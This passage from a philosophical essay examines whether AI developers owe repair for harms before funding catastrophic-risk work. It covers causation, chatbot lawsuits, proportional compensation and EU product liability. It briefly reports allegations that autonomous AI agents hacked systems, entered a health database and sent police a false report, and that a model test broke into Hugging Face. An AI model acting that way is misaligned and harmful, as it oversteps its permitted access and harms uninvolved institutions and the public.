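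The continuity thesis does not easily explain why these reasons apply especially to the wrongdoer. If the reason is the labeller's health, everyone has it, including companies that never employed her. If the reason is that this developer must not damage her health, only this developer has it, but paying for treatment afterwards comes too late to satisfy it. A defender of the thesis could perhaps avoid both problems by saying that the developer has a reason to see that she does not end up worse off because of what it did. That reason is the developer's own, and treatment partly satisfies it. But it closely resembles Barry and Øverland's idea of giving rise to a cost, so the continuity thesis may depend on that idea instead of giving it independent support.

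The legal theorist Sandy Steel calls Gardner's version of the thesis "reasons continuity" and contrasts it with "rights continuity", the view that the victim's right itself survives the wrong. Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein, who follow Kant, take the second view. They hold that what belonged to the victim before the accident still belongs to her, and that the wrongdoer must give her the nearest equivalent.

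In *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them*, Fornaroli rejects both versions. His main example, taken from James Penner, is a driver who carelessly crashes into Mick Jagger. Jagger breaks a leg and loses £2 million because he has to cancel a tour, and he loses another £500,000 on his wrecked Rolls-Royce. If the driver had crashed just as carelessly into a pensioner in an old car, he would have owed far less. Fornaroli thinks the driver would have violated the victim's right to the same degree in either accident, so the right cannot explain why he owes Jagger more.

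He also objects that Kantians such as Weinrib take their view of what belongs to whom from existing private law. That is little help when people dispute the law itself. For example, artists whose work developers used without permission want to know whether the law should have protected them, and a theory that starts from the entitlements the law already recognizes cannot answer that question.

Fornaroli disputes Gardner's version, arguing that promises are a special case because a person who makes one offers to act for someone else's benefit. The careless driver made no promise to Jagger, and his duty to drive carefully past Jagger at a particular moment ended when that moment passed, whether or not he fulfilled it, just as Oedipus's duty not to kill his father ended with the killing. Fornaroli adds that someone can respect all the reasons behind a duty and still breach it. A driver who runs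 a red light at night after checking that the road is empty endangers nobody and sets no bad example, but she has still breached her duty to stop.

These examples damage Gardner's view less than Fornaroli thinks. Gardner agreed that the original duty ends once it is too late to perform it, so the Oedipus example does not count against him. The red light example shows that acting on the reasons for a duty is different from performing the duty. Gardner accepted this and claimed only that the remaining reasons can create a new duty.

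Fornaroli proposes instead that a wrong shows neglect of the victim's status as a moral agent, whose interests should limit what other people do. To correct the wrong, the wrongdoer must show that he takes that status seriously. Neglect in this sense does not depend on what he was thinking. An overconfident driver may sincerely believe he is safe and still give other people's safety too little weight. But a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own has not neglected anyone, so he has nothing to correct, however terrible he feels. On this view, the premise is rightly limited to wrongful injuries.

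Fornaroli models correction on apology. Paying for the damage a wrong has caused is one good way to correct it, but there are others. He treats who should bear the cost as mainly a question of distributive justice. In 1980 a missile shot down an Italian airliner and killed all 81 people on board. Nobody could establish who had fired it, and the airline had to bear the costs and eventually went bankrupt, although Fornaroli says it was in no way responsible. He thinks this was unfair, and that corrective justice alone cannot determine who should have paid. New Zealand has a public scheme that covers personal injuries whether or not anyone was at fault.

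If Fornaroli is right, the first premise combines two claims that need separate arguments. The developer owes the people it has wronged some show of respect, but society must decide by other means who owes them money. It will often be fair to make a rich company that caused the injury pay, since Fornaroli accepts that responsibility for an accident is one reason to charge someone for it.

On his view, companies may owe more than ordinary compensation. When a company breaks safety rules to cut costs and an accident follows, he thinks it can show respect for the victims by giving them all the profit it made from the breach. If a developer saved $30 million by skipping a required test, and the untested product then caused one user a loss of $2 million, the user would receive fifteen times her loss.

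Even so, the theory seems to reverse the victim's priorities. Someone with a broken leg wants treatment mainly because her leg is broken, and only secondarily as a sign of respect. Fornaroli also accepts that a careless driver who hits nobody has a duty to correct the wrong, though a mouthed apology is usually enough. On the continuity thesis as Psarras understands it, a speeding driver who has hurt no one has nothing to repair and should slow down. If a developer carelessly releases a dangerous model and by luck harms no one, Psarras's reading would require it only to stop, while Fornaroli's would have it owe amends to everyone it put at risk, possibly millions of people.

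### Saving one victim or many strangers

These theories give different reasons for the duty of repair, but none quantifies how strict it is. A rescue case shows why this matters. Suppose you are carrying a ladder along a pier, turn round carelessly and knock a man into the sea. Nearby, a boat has capsized through no fault of yours, and *n* strangers are drowning. Your only life raft can reach the man or the strangers, but not both.

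Let saving each stranger count as 1, and let saving the man count as *w*, where *w* is greater than 1 because you put him in the water. You should save the man if

*w* > *n*

and the strangers if *n* > *w*. If *w* is 5, you should save him when there are four strangers or fewer, and the strangers when there are six or more. With exactly five, the two sides balance. A higher *w* moves the dividing line but cannot remove it, because for any finite *w* there is a larger whole number of strangers. You would have to save the man in every case only if *w* were infinite.

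The first premise therefore requires only that *w* be greater than 1. Neither Barry and Øverland's arguments nor Gardner's justify the infinite *w* that the strict-order reading requires.

The best reason to make *w* large is that if the man drowns, you will have killed him, but if the strangers drown, you will only have failed to save them. Killing is usually much worse, which is why Burri and Christie's bystander must not set off the mudslide even to save her own life. But she has not yet done anything to the villagers and can avoid killing them by staying where she is, whereas you have already knocked the man into the water and must now decide whom to rescue. If you had pushed him in deliberately, many people would want to give him a higher *w*, but probably not an infinite one.

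There is also a reason to keep *w* fairly low. The driver's limit in the cycling example was 100 times the passer-by's, but this doesn't mean *w* should be 100, because those limits concern losses that the driver himself must bear. He should bear more of the loss because he gave rise to it, but that gives him no obvious right to pass it on to somebody else. On the pier, if you put your victim first, the loss falls on the strangers, who had nothing to do with the accident. You might have to accept a much greater risk to your own life for the man you knocked in than for a stranger, and still have only a slightly stronger reason to send him the raft.

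Likewise, a developer's wrongdoing is a strong reason to fund repair from profits, executives' pay or dividends, but a weaker reason to fund it with money for work that protects other people.

A defender of strict order could object to adding up the strangers' claims. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people we could save does not by itself decide whom we should save. If we instead compare the man's claim with each stranger's claim, one at a time, his is always stronger because *w* is greater than 1. This gives him priority over any number of strangers, even if *w* is finite.

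The objection is especially strong when the danger is uncertain. In the example of the $100 million firm, the catastrophe programme would make each of the million people at risk only slightly safer, which is a small benefit compared with treatment for one person's severe trauma. If we compare people's claims one at a time and never add them together, the injured person may have a stronger claim than any of the million, however many lives the programme would save on average.

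But this way of comparing claims would also rule out much of public health. A vaccine may spare each child only a very small risk of death and still save thousands of children. A health service that refused to add their claims together would have to treat one serious injury before vaccinating any of them. Few people would accept this, so most must think that small benefits to many people can add up. Someone who accepts the vaccine programme but still thinks developers must repair harm before reducing risk would have to explain why it is wrong to add claims together when the developer caused the injury.

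If you do save the strangers, you still owe something to the man's family. On Gardner's account, this is because most of your reasons for not knocking him into the sea remain unsatisfied. You might owe the family an explanation, an apology and money to replace his income, which the no-credit reading also implies.

### What guilty people do

Psychologists have studied something close to this choice by making people feel guilty towards one person and then observing how they treat others. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports a series of experiments that induced guilt and measured behaviour in several ways. Guilty people did more for their victim, but in a way that disadvantaged other people around them rather than themselves.

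These results suggest that people feel drawn to put their own victims first, as the first premise would predict, but they are poor evidence that people ought to do so at strangers' expense. The participants kept their own share intact and moved the cost of repair onto people who had done nothing wrong, which is the opposite of what Barry and Øverland's argument supports. Similarly, a company that felt guilty about a user's death might pay the family out of its safety budget rather than its profits.

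*The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* describes an experiment on the same model. The researchers randomly assigned 30 undergraduates in Palermo to a guilt or control condition, 15 in each, and tested whether guilty people in a three-person situation would help their victim to the detriment of the third person. Groups of 15 are large enough to reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly one standard deviation. The researchers call the experiment a limited laboratory test that cannot generalise to other samples.

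Guilt also seems to depend on whether the damage remains. *The exemplary social emotion guilt* (de Hooge, 2012) found in five experiments that when another person repaired the damage, the wrongdoer felt less guilty, had less intention of making amends and behaved less helpfully. The continuity thesis can explain part of this, because if someone else restores the victim's health, the wrongdoer has one less reason to act. Fornaroli would say that the wrongdoer still has to correct his own neglect, which a third party's payment cannot do for him.

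The wrongdoer may also owe money. If a public health service treats a traumatised labeller, it bears a cost that the developer caused. By Barry and Øverland's reasoning, the developer has a stronger responsibility than other taxpayers to reimburse the service.

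## When an AI developer counts as having caused a harm

The second premise of the repair-first argument is that AI developers have wrongfully injured people. Whether that is true depends on when supplying software counts as injuring someone, which is harder to judge than whether a driver who hits a cyclist has injured her. By early September 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, physical injury or death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Three months later, no court had decided in any of them whether ChatGPT caused the injury. The allegations may still be true, and a developer may know from its own records that it did harm, but everyone else has to judge the premise on incomplete evidence.

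### Doing, enabling and allowing

Philosophers usually contrast doing harm with allowing it. Barry and Øverland add a third category, enabling harm. If a loaded cart is at the top of a hill and a man is at the bottom, someone who pushes the cart into him does the harm. If the cart is already rolling towards a log that would stop it, someone who drags the log away enables the harm. Someone who supplies a means, such as a dealer who sells a murderer his rifle, also enables harm. A passer-by who could block the cart but does nothing allows the harm. Barry and Øverland report evidence that people without philosophical training also distinguish the three.

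Philippa Foot treated removing an obstacle to harm as one way of allowing harm, and some philosophers have concluded that enabling harm in this way is no worse than standing by. Barry and Øverland disagree because removing the obstacle, like doing harm directly, gives rise to the harm, whereas standing by does not. They conclude that enabling harm typically brings stricter responsibilities than allowing it, though enabling harm is not morally equivalent to doing it.

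When a chatbot user harms himself, the developer may have caused, enabled or allowed the harm, depending on what the chatbot did. If its replies gave him a wish to die that he did not have before, the product caused harm much as a faulty machine does. If he had already made up his mind and the replies gave him information he lacked, the developer enabled the harm. If the chatbot kept helping with his homework while he showed signs of despair, the developer allowed a harm it might have prevented. The company chose the training that shaped the replies, even though nobody there wrote them, so it resembles the maker of a faulty machine more than a paper mill whose paper someone used for a cruel letter.

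A developer whose model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers has enabled the attack. How much it contributed depends partly on whether the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere. Some recent incidents involve no criminal. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups allege that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent Philadelphia police a false report. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If the allegations are true, these acts did not depend on an attacker's choice, which brings the developers closer to doing harm themselves. The groups want a court order governing the companies' conduct, so a victory would not compensate anyone.

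With a labelling contractor, the result depends on who controlled the work. Say a contractor makes its staff view violent images for ten hours a day without counselling. The contractor does the harm, and the developer that supplied the images and the money enables it. If the developer also set the hours and paid too little to cover counselling, it arguably shares in doing the harm. If it paid for counselling and the contractor secretly kept the money, the developer still enabled the injury but may not be at fault. (The United Nations' standards for business sort such cases into cause, contribution and linkage.)

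### When somebody else makes the final choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causes. If a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife, the shop that sold it did not cause the injury. The chain may hold if the person who acts is a child, is deluded or lacks important information, or if the defendant had a duty to guard against that act. In 1948, for example, an English court made a decorator pay for valuables that a thief took after the decorator left a client's house unlocked.

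The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company cited his own account of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Its defence also relies on Raine's own choices, as its lawyers argued that his "misuse" had caused or contributed to any harm, in a filing quoted by Futurism. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the parents' complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context.

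Earlier suicidal thoughts make it less certain that the chatbot made a difference, but they cannot rule it out, because a chatbot can still contribute to harming someone who was already at risk. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but the harmful replies, if there were any, could still have had an effect. Misuse is the weakest of the three defences when the user is a distressed 16-year-old, because Hart and Honoré would hardly have called that user's choice free and informed. A company with many teenage users can also expect some of them to ignore its terms.

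California courts ask whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm (Ayanian 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). A death can have several such factors, so OpenAI would not escape liability merely by showing that Raine's illness was one of them.

Some of these defences would not work in other suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, says that he had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. If a court accepts this, OpenAI cannot attribute his suicide to an earlier illness. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed their daughter's schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. On their account, she thought she was following medical advice,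 so she did not choose to die.

Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in state court. OpenAI may be able to argue that he misused the product, but that would not put his mother at fault, because she took no part in the conversations.

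### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, wounded 27 more and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. By September, 37 claims over the shooting named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The provincial government sued as well.

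The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police. Encouragement that strengthened her intention would come close to doing harm, and practical help would enable harm. Failing to call the police would, by itself, only allow it. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

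Allowing a harm can still be wrongful if one has a duty to prevent it. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Whether a chatbot company has a similar duty is unsettled. OpenAI knew enough to close the account, but an employee who reads a violent conversation cannot always tell a plan from a story, and a company that reported every such user would send police to many harmless people. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

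Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police to the banned account (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). This looks like an admission that OpenAI should have acted differently. It does not establish that a warning in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later, because that would have depended on how police responded.

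OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports its argument that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The motion is about where to hold the trial, but this list includes other institutions that might have prevented the deaths. A jury could accept that those institutions also failed and still find OpenAI negligent.

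### State suits and rulings so far

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

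The states' case against OpenAI is simpler than a bereaved family's because, if OpenAI misled parents, no user's choice came between its conduct and the deception. A state that sues over deceptive claims also does not usually have to prove that they led to a particular death. It could therefore win without showing that OpenAI owes repair to any family, and penalties normally go to the state.

Judges have mostly decided whether and where suits may proceed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims to proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of a boy named Sewell. Tech Justice Law (2025), which worked on the case, called the decision "truly historic". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before the court decided whether the chatbot caused his death, and that the court in the Raine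 case has not resolved duty, defect or causation.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Two months later, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit by Soelberg's estate while the state suit continued. He found that claims about suicide and claims about violence to a third party could have different outcomes (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

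On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, over OpenAI's objection. CP24 reports that she called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". She did not decide whether those responses contributed to the shooting.

### Several companies in one supply chain

A chatbot may depend on one company's model, another's training data and a third's app. If it hurts someone, each company can argue that the others' contributions were enough to cause the harm. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, so sometimes all of them escape liability.

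Suppose four data centres each leak 40 units of a chemical into a river, and 100 units are enough to kill a fish farm's stock. Each operator can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without its leak, because the other three leaks total 120 units. Yet the leaks killed the fish. Hart and Honoré, and later the legal scholar Richard Wright, proposed a test under which a leak counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to kill the fish. Any three leaks are enough, but any two total only 80 units, so each leak is a necessary part of a set of three and all four operators count as causes.

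The test does not determine how much each contributor must pay. If the fish were worth $200,000, under joint and several liability the farmer can collect the whole sum from any one operator, who can then seek $50,000 from each of the others. If each operator owes only its own share and one is bankrupt, the farmer loses $50,000. Joint and several liability seems fairer to the victim, since the operators can settle their shares among themselves after he has his money. But it can be harsh on a small contributor, such as an app maker that added a little to a harm caused mainly by a much larger developer's model.

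### Causing harm without fault

Raine's parents plead both negligence and strict liability. For the strict liability claim, they would have to prove causation but not carelessness. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Ayanian notes that American courts have typically viewed software as a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. In a group of cases about young people's use of social media, a California judge held that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim go ahead.

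The lawyers Bosman, Park and Robinson think courts are becoming more willing to treat AI as a product (*Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). They quote a distinction between defects in an app and "ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would be a defect in the app. A reply that praises suicide is harder to classify, because the complaint concerns both the words and the system that produced them.

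Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that OpenAI won a suit brought by Mark Walters over a false statement about him that ChatGPT had given a journalist. The judge refused to hold the company liable merely for operating a system that can make errors, since that would be strict liability. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and the journalist had quickly recognised the error, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases about deaths.

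A developer might run every test that experts recommend and still release a model that gives one user a disastrous answer nobody could have predicted. Holding the developer strictly liable for that answer would not support the second premise, which covers only wrongful injuries. On Fornaroli's view, the developer would have nothing to correct, but on Barry and Øverland's, it should still bear more of the cost than a stranger.

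A Minnesota court faced a similar problem in 1910. A crew had kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court made the shipowner pay for the damage, even though the crew had acted sensibly and done nothing wrong. It seemed unfair for the shipowner to benefit from saving the ship while the dock owner bore the loss.

A developer with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position. It cannot predict which users a rare failure will hurt, but it knows there will probably be some, and it earns money from the rest. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should pay for harm they cause, even without fault, if the risk they impose on others is much greater than the risk others impose on them. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but a chatbot's users impose almost no comparable risk on its developer. This is a good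 argument that developers have some duty to repair harm even when they are not at fault. However, it treats payment as a fair cost of doing business, so it supports ranking repair above beneficence less strongly than an argument from wrongdoing does. A developer would still commit a wrong if it refused to pay what it fairly owed.

### Fourteen deaths where ten were expected

Sometimes a company's product has almost certainly killed people, but nobody can tell which ones. Suppose researchers follow a large group of chatbot users for a year. From the death rate among similar people who do not use the chatbot, they expect 10 suicides, but 14 occur. The product may account for the difference:

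14 − 10 = 4 deaths

If the researchers know nothing else about the people who died, the chance that the product caused any particular death is

4 / 14 ≈ 29%

A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that her account is more than 50% likely to be true. On these figures all 14 families lose, even though the company has caused about four deaths and, if it was careless, owes repair to about four families.

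The families would pass the test only if deaths more than doubled. With 21 deaths, the product would account for 11 and each family would have a 52% chance of being right, so all 21 would win. Proportional compensation avoids this jump by paying each family its loss multiplied by the chance that the product caused the death. If each loss is worth $1 million, the two rules compare as follows:

| | 14 deaths | 21 deaths |
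|---|---|---|
| Deaths due to the product | 4 | 11 |
| Chance that it caused any one death | 29% | 52% |
| Company pays under all-or-nothing | $0 | $21 million |
| Company pays under proportional compensation | $4 million | $11 million |
| Each family receives under proportional compensation | About $286,000 | About $524,000 |

Proportional compensation makes the company pay for exactly the harm it did, and gives it a reason to prevent that harm. With 14 deaths, a $1 million safeguard that would have saved all four people doesn't reduce the company's compensation payments under the all-or-nothing rule, but reduces them by $4 million under the proportional one.

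The drawback is that no family gets the right amount. The four families to whom the company owes $1 million each receive about $714,000 too little, and the other ten each receive about $286,000 that it does not owe them. These errors add up to $5.7 million, compared with $4 million if the court awards nothing, so a court that wanted only to minimise the total error should keep the all-or-nothing rule. But under that rule the four families bear the whole error and the company gains from it. That is a poor way to treat people the company has wronged, since it still has a duty to them even if nobody can tell which families they are.

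California's Supreme Court accepted a version of proportional payment in 1980. Women with cancer sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, but could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its market share. In the chatbot example, the uncertainty is about whether the product contributed to the death at all, rather than who made it, and courts have been more reluctant to divide damages in cases like that.

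The 29% figure is uncertain because the extra deaths could be due to chance. Even if the chatbot were harmless, a group with 10 expected deaths would have 14 or more about one time in seven. In a larger study, if researchers expected 100 deaths and found 140, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But the figure for each family would still be 29%, so the stronger evidence that the chatbot kills people would not bring any of them closer to winning.

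Evidence about an individual can raise the probability that the product caused that person's death. Suppose the chat logs show the chatbot encouraging the user to die, and that such logs are five times as common among deaths the product caused as among the others. If the odds that the product caused the death were 4 to 10 (a 29% chance) before considering the logs, they become 20 to 10 (a 67% chance). This is one reason the families and OpenAI argue so much about what the logs show.

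The true figure may also be higher because the product may prevent some deaths while causing others. If it prevented 5 of the 10 expected deaths and caused 9 new ones, the total would still be 14, but the product would have caused 9 of them, or 64%. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in the late 1980s why excess deaths can understate the number a hazard has caused. If ChatGPT's referrals to crisis services prevent deaths, the excess might not include some of the deaths that its other replies cause.

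### Acting on a suspicion

Courts demand strong evidence partly because making someone pay for a harm he did not cause is a serious matter. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, argued that people deciding what they themselves owe should use a different standard. He accepted that ethics, like law, needs rules about who must prove what and how strongly. But he thought these rules should err in favour of victims who are acutely deprived, and that people who merely suspect they may have contributed substantially to such deprivation should try to address it.

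A developer that saw 14 deaths instead of 10 in its own data would then have to act without waiting for a court order, perhaps by paying for the treatment of surviving users in a similar condition. If its suspicion proved wrong, it would have lost some money, but a sick person would still have received care. Waiting could leave someone the company had injured without treatment when she most needed it.

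One objection is that a duty based on suspicion gives developers a reason not to investigate. A developer that never studies its users may never suspect that it has hurt them, and so would escape a duty that more careful developers bear. Barry's principle therefore needs an additional duty to investigate, at least for a company that holds the chat logs and has been told of serious injuries.

Another objection is that Barry's argument may cover treatment for injured users better than compensation for the families of the dead. The argument concerns people who are acutely deprived, and Barry was writing about deprivation beyond state borders. A user in a psychotic episode who cannot afford treatment seems close to the people he had in mind. A bereaved family with a comfortable income has suffered a terrible loss but may not be deprived in his sense.

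It may also seem excessive to ask as much of someone who only suspects that she contributed as of someone who knows. One solution is to reduce the demand according to the probability. In the cycling example, the passer-by had to pay up to $500 and the driver up to $50,000. Someone with a 29% chance of having caused the injury might have to pay up to

$500 + 0.29 × ($50,000 − $500) ≈ $14,900

This calculation is only a suggestion, and Barry's principle does not depend on it. But the calculation shows that a suspicion can justify much more than charity without justifying full compensation.

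Companies may fear that a court will treat an offer of help as an admission of fault. The rules of American federal courts partly address this by barring claimants from using an offer to pay medical expenses as proof of liability. A developer could therefore fund treatment and still dispute that it caused the harm.

If Barry is right, critics can ask developers to help injured people before anyone has proved the second premise. But without that proof, critics cannot call the money a debt the developer certainly owes, which is the kind of debt the no-credit reading concerns.

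### The European Union's new rules on proof

The European Union has made causation easier to prove in some cases. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

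A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity still makes either point excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

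The directive also limits the defence that somebody else made the final choice. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker exploiting a weakness in a company's software, does not reduce the company's liability. A court can reduce it if the victim was at fault, so OpenAI's argument about misuse could still matter in a European case. A company generally escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so the unlucky developer that ran every recommended test might owe nothing. Member states may remove that defence, however.

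Chatbots are a further difficulty because, under the preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a painful reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer might compare a chatbot's bad advice to the newspaper's. The claimant would answer that her complaint is about the software that generated the advice. This seems the better argument, since a newspaper does not compose a new answer for each reader.

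The directive would not clearly help the 14 families. A 29% chance does not make causation likely, so they could not use the rule for complex cases. They might do better by proving that the chatbot lacked a necessary safeguard and that suicide is typically consistent with such a defect. The court would then presume causation for all 14, and the company would reply that each death had a 71% chance of happening anyway. If the court accepted that reply, the families would again have to prove causation themselves; otherwise, the company would pay for about ten deaths it did not cause.

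## Whether reducing catastrophic risk is beneficence

The third premise of the repair-first argument, that developers' spending on catastrophic risk is beneficence, is the weakest of the four. Suppose a driver pays to have her worn brakes replaced. The pedestrians she would otherwise have hit are better off, but she has not given them anything, because she had no right to endanger them. Replacing the brakes is part of her duty not to harm. A developer that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw in its own model is in much the same position.

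If a developer's duty to reduce future risk arises from its own conduct, as its duty to repair past harm does, critics have to show that repairing old harm matters more than avoiding new harm.

### Three kinds of risk spending

Own-risk prevention lowers the chance that a developer's own systems will cause harm. Examples are testing a model before release and guarding it against theft. The tests can themselves be dangerous. One led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and containing that test would not have been a favour to Hugging Face. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in.

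Some of the steps developers take to reduce risk from their own models guard against misuse. Suppose a filter stops a model from helping a terrorist make a virus. Without the filter, the terrorist would have done the harm and the developer would have enabled it. Barry and Øverland treat enabling harm more strictly than standing by, so using the filter also falls under the duty not to harm.

Wider risk reduction lowers risks that other developers or actors create. A developer might help DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, or warn a rival about a flaw. This is beneficence if the developer had no part in creating the risk, but sometimes it did. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released for anyone to download and modify. Weil thinks the release plausibly helped other companies catch up, which could push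 the leading developers to rush out products carelessly. Someone hurt by one of those products could not realistically sue Meta. But Meta would still have added to the risk, so its work to reduce that risk would not be purely beneficence.

General safety research, such as work on how to read a model's internal workings, may help everyone. Weil calls safety research a public good, which developers tend to underfund even if they expect to pay for the harm their systems cause. A developer may owe this research to the people its next model would endanger, even though others would benefit too. If it cannot release the model safely without the research, those people can insist that it either do the research or hold the model back. Publishing the results so that rivals can use them is beneficence.

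| Spending | Example | Governing duty | Who can complain if the developer cuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-risk prevention | Testing its own model before release | Duty not to harm | Anyone the model endangers |
| Wider risk reduction | Helping to screen DNA orders | Beneficence, unless the developer helped create the risk | Nobody in particular |
| General research | Learning to read a model's internal workings | Duty not to harm, as far as its own products need the research; otherwise beneficence | People its own products endanger |

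### The $100 million firm again

The example of the firm with $100 million did not specify whose models created the risk. Under weighting, the choice was close only on the pessimistic forecast. On that forecast, the programme averts 100 expected deaths, with each death averted worth $1 million, and takes $20 million from the people the firm has injured and $60 million from its other purposes. The firm should then fund it only if *w*, the weight of repair relative to ordinary benefit, is less than 2.

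That answer is right if the risk comes wholly from rivals' models, since the firm would be protecting strangers from somebody else.

If the risk comes wholly from the firm's own models, the firm itself would be killing these people. Suppose that harm a firm is about to cause has the same extra weight as harm it has already caused. On the pessimistic forecast, the firm should run the programme if

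100*w* > 20*w* + 60

This holds whenever *w* is above 0.75, and anyone who thinks repair matters more than charity sets *w* above 1. A higher *w* favoured the injured people when the risk came from rivals, but here it favours the programme, because the programme would prevent $100 million of harm that the firm itself would cause, while the victims would go without only $20 million.

If the risk comes from both, let *s* be the share of the averted deaths that the firm's own models would have caused. The condition becomes

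100(*sw* + 1 − *s*) > 20*w* + 60

If *s* is one half, the firm should run the programme for any *w* above 1. If *w* is 5, it should do so once *s* exceeds 15%. Once *s* reaches 20%, it should run the programme however high *w* is, because it would prevent at least as much of its own harm as it left unrepaired.

Calling risk reduction a duty does not justify a programme that achieves almost nothing. If the programme would avert only 10 expected deaths, the firm should pay its victims instead, regardless of where the risk comes from.

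If the risk is the firm's own, set-aside also permits the programme, because that rule restricts only gifts. Strict order still forbids it.

### Why respect comes before repair

These sums gave past and future harm the same weight, which critics may not accept. The legal scholar Gregory Keating supplied part of a defence in "The Priority of Respect over Repair" (2012). He argued that the core of tort law is the duty to respect other people's rights by not injuring them, and that repair is what someone owes after failing to do so. Many other theorists treat the duty to repair as the core. But a town where drivers injure nobody is obviously doing better than one where drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year and compensate them all, and if repair were the main point, the two towns would be doing equally well.

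Keating's point is mainly that the duty not to injure explains why there is a duty of repair. A developer with a limited budget also needs to know whether avoiding a new injury takes priority over repairing an old one. Gardner's continuity thesis leads to an answer because it treats repair as the next best way to act on the reasons against injuring someone.

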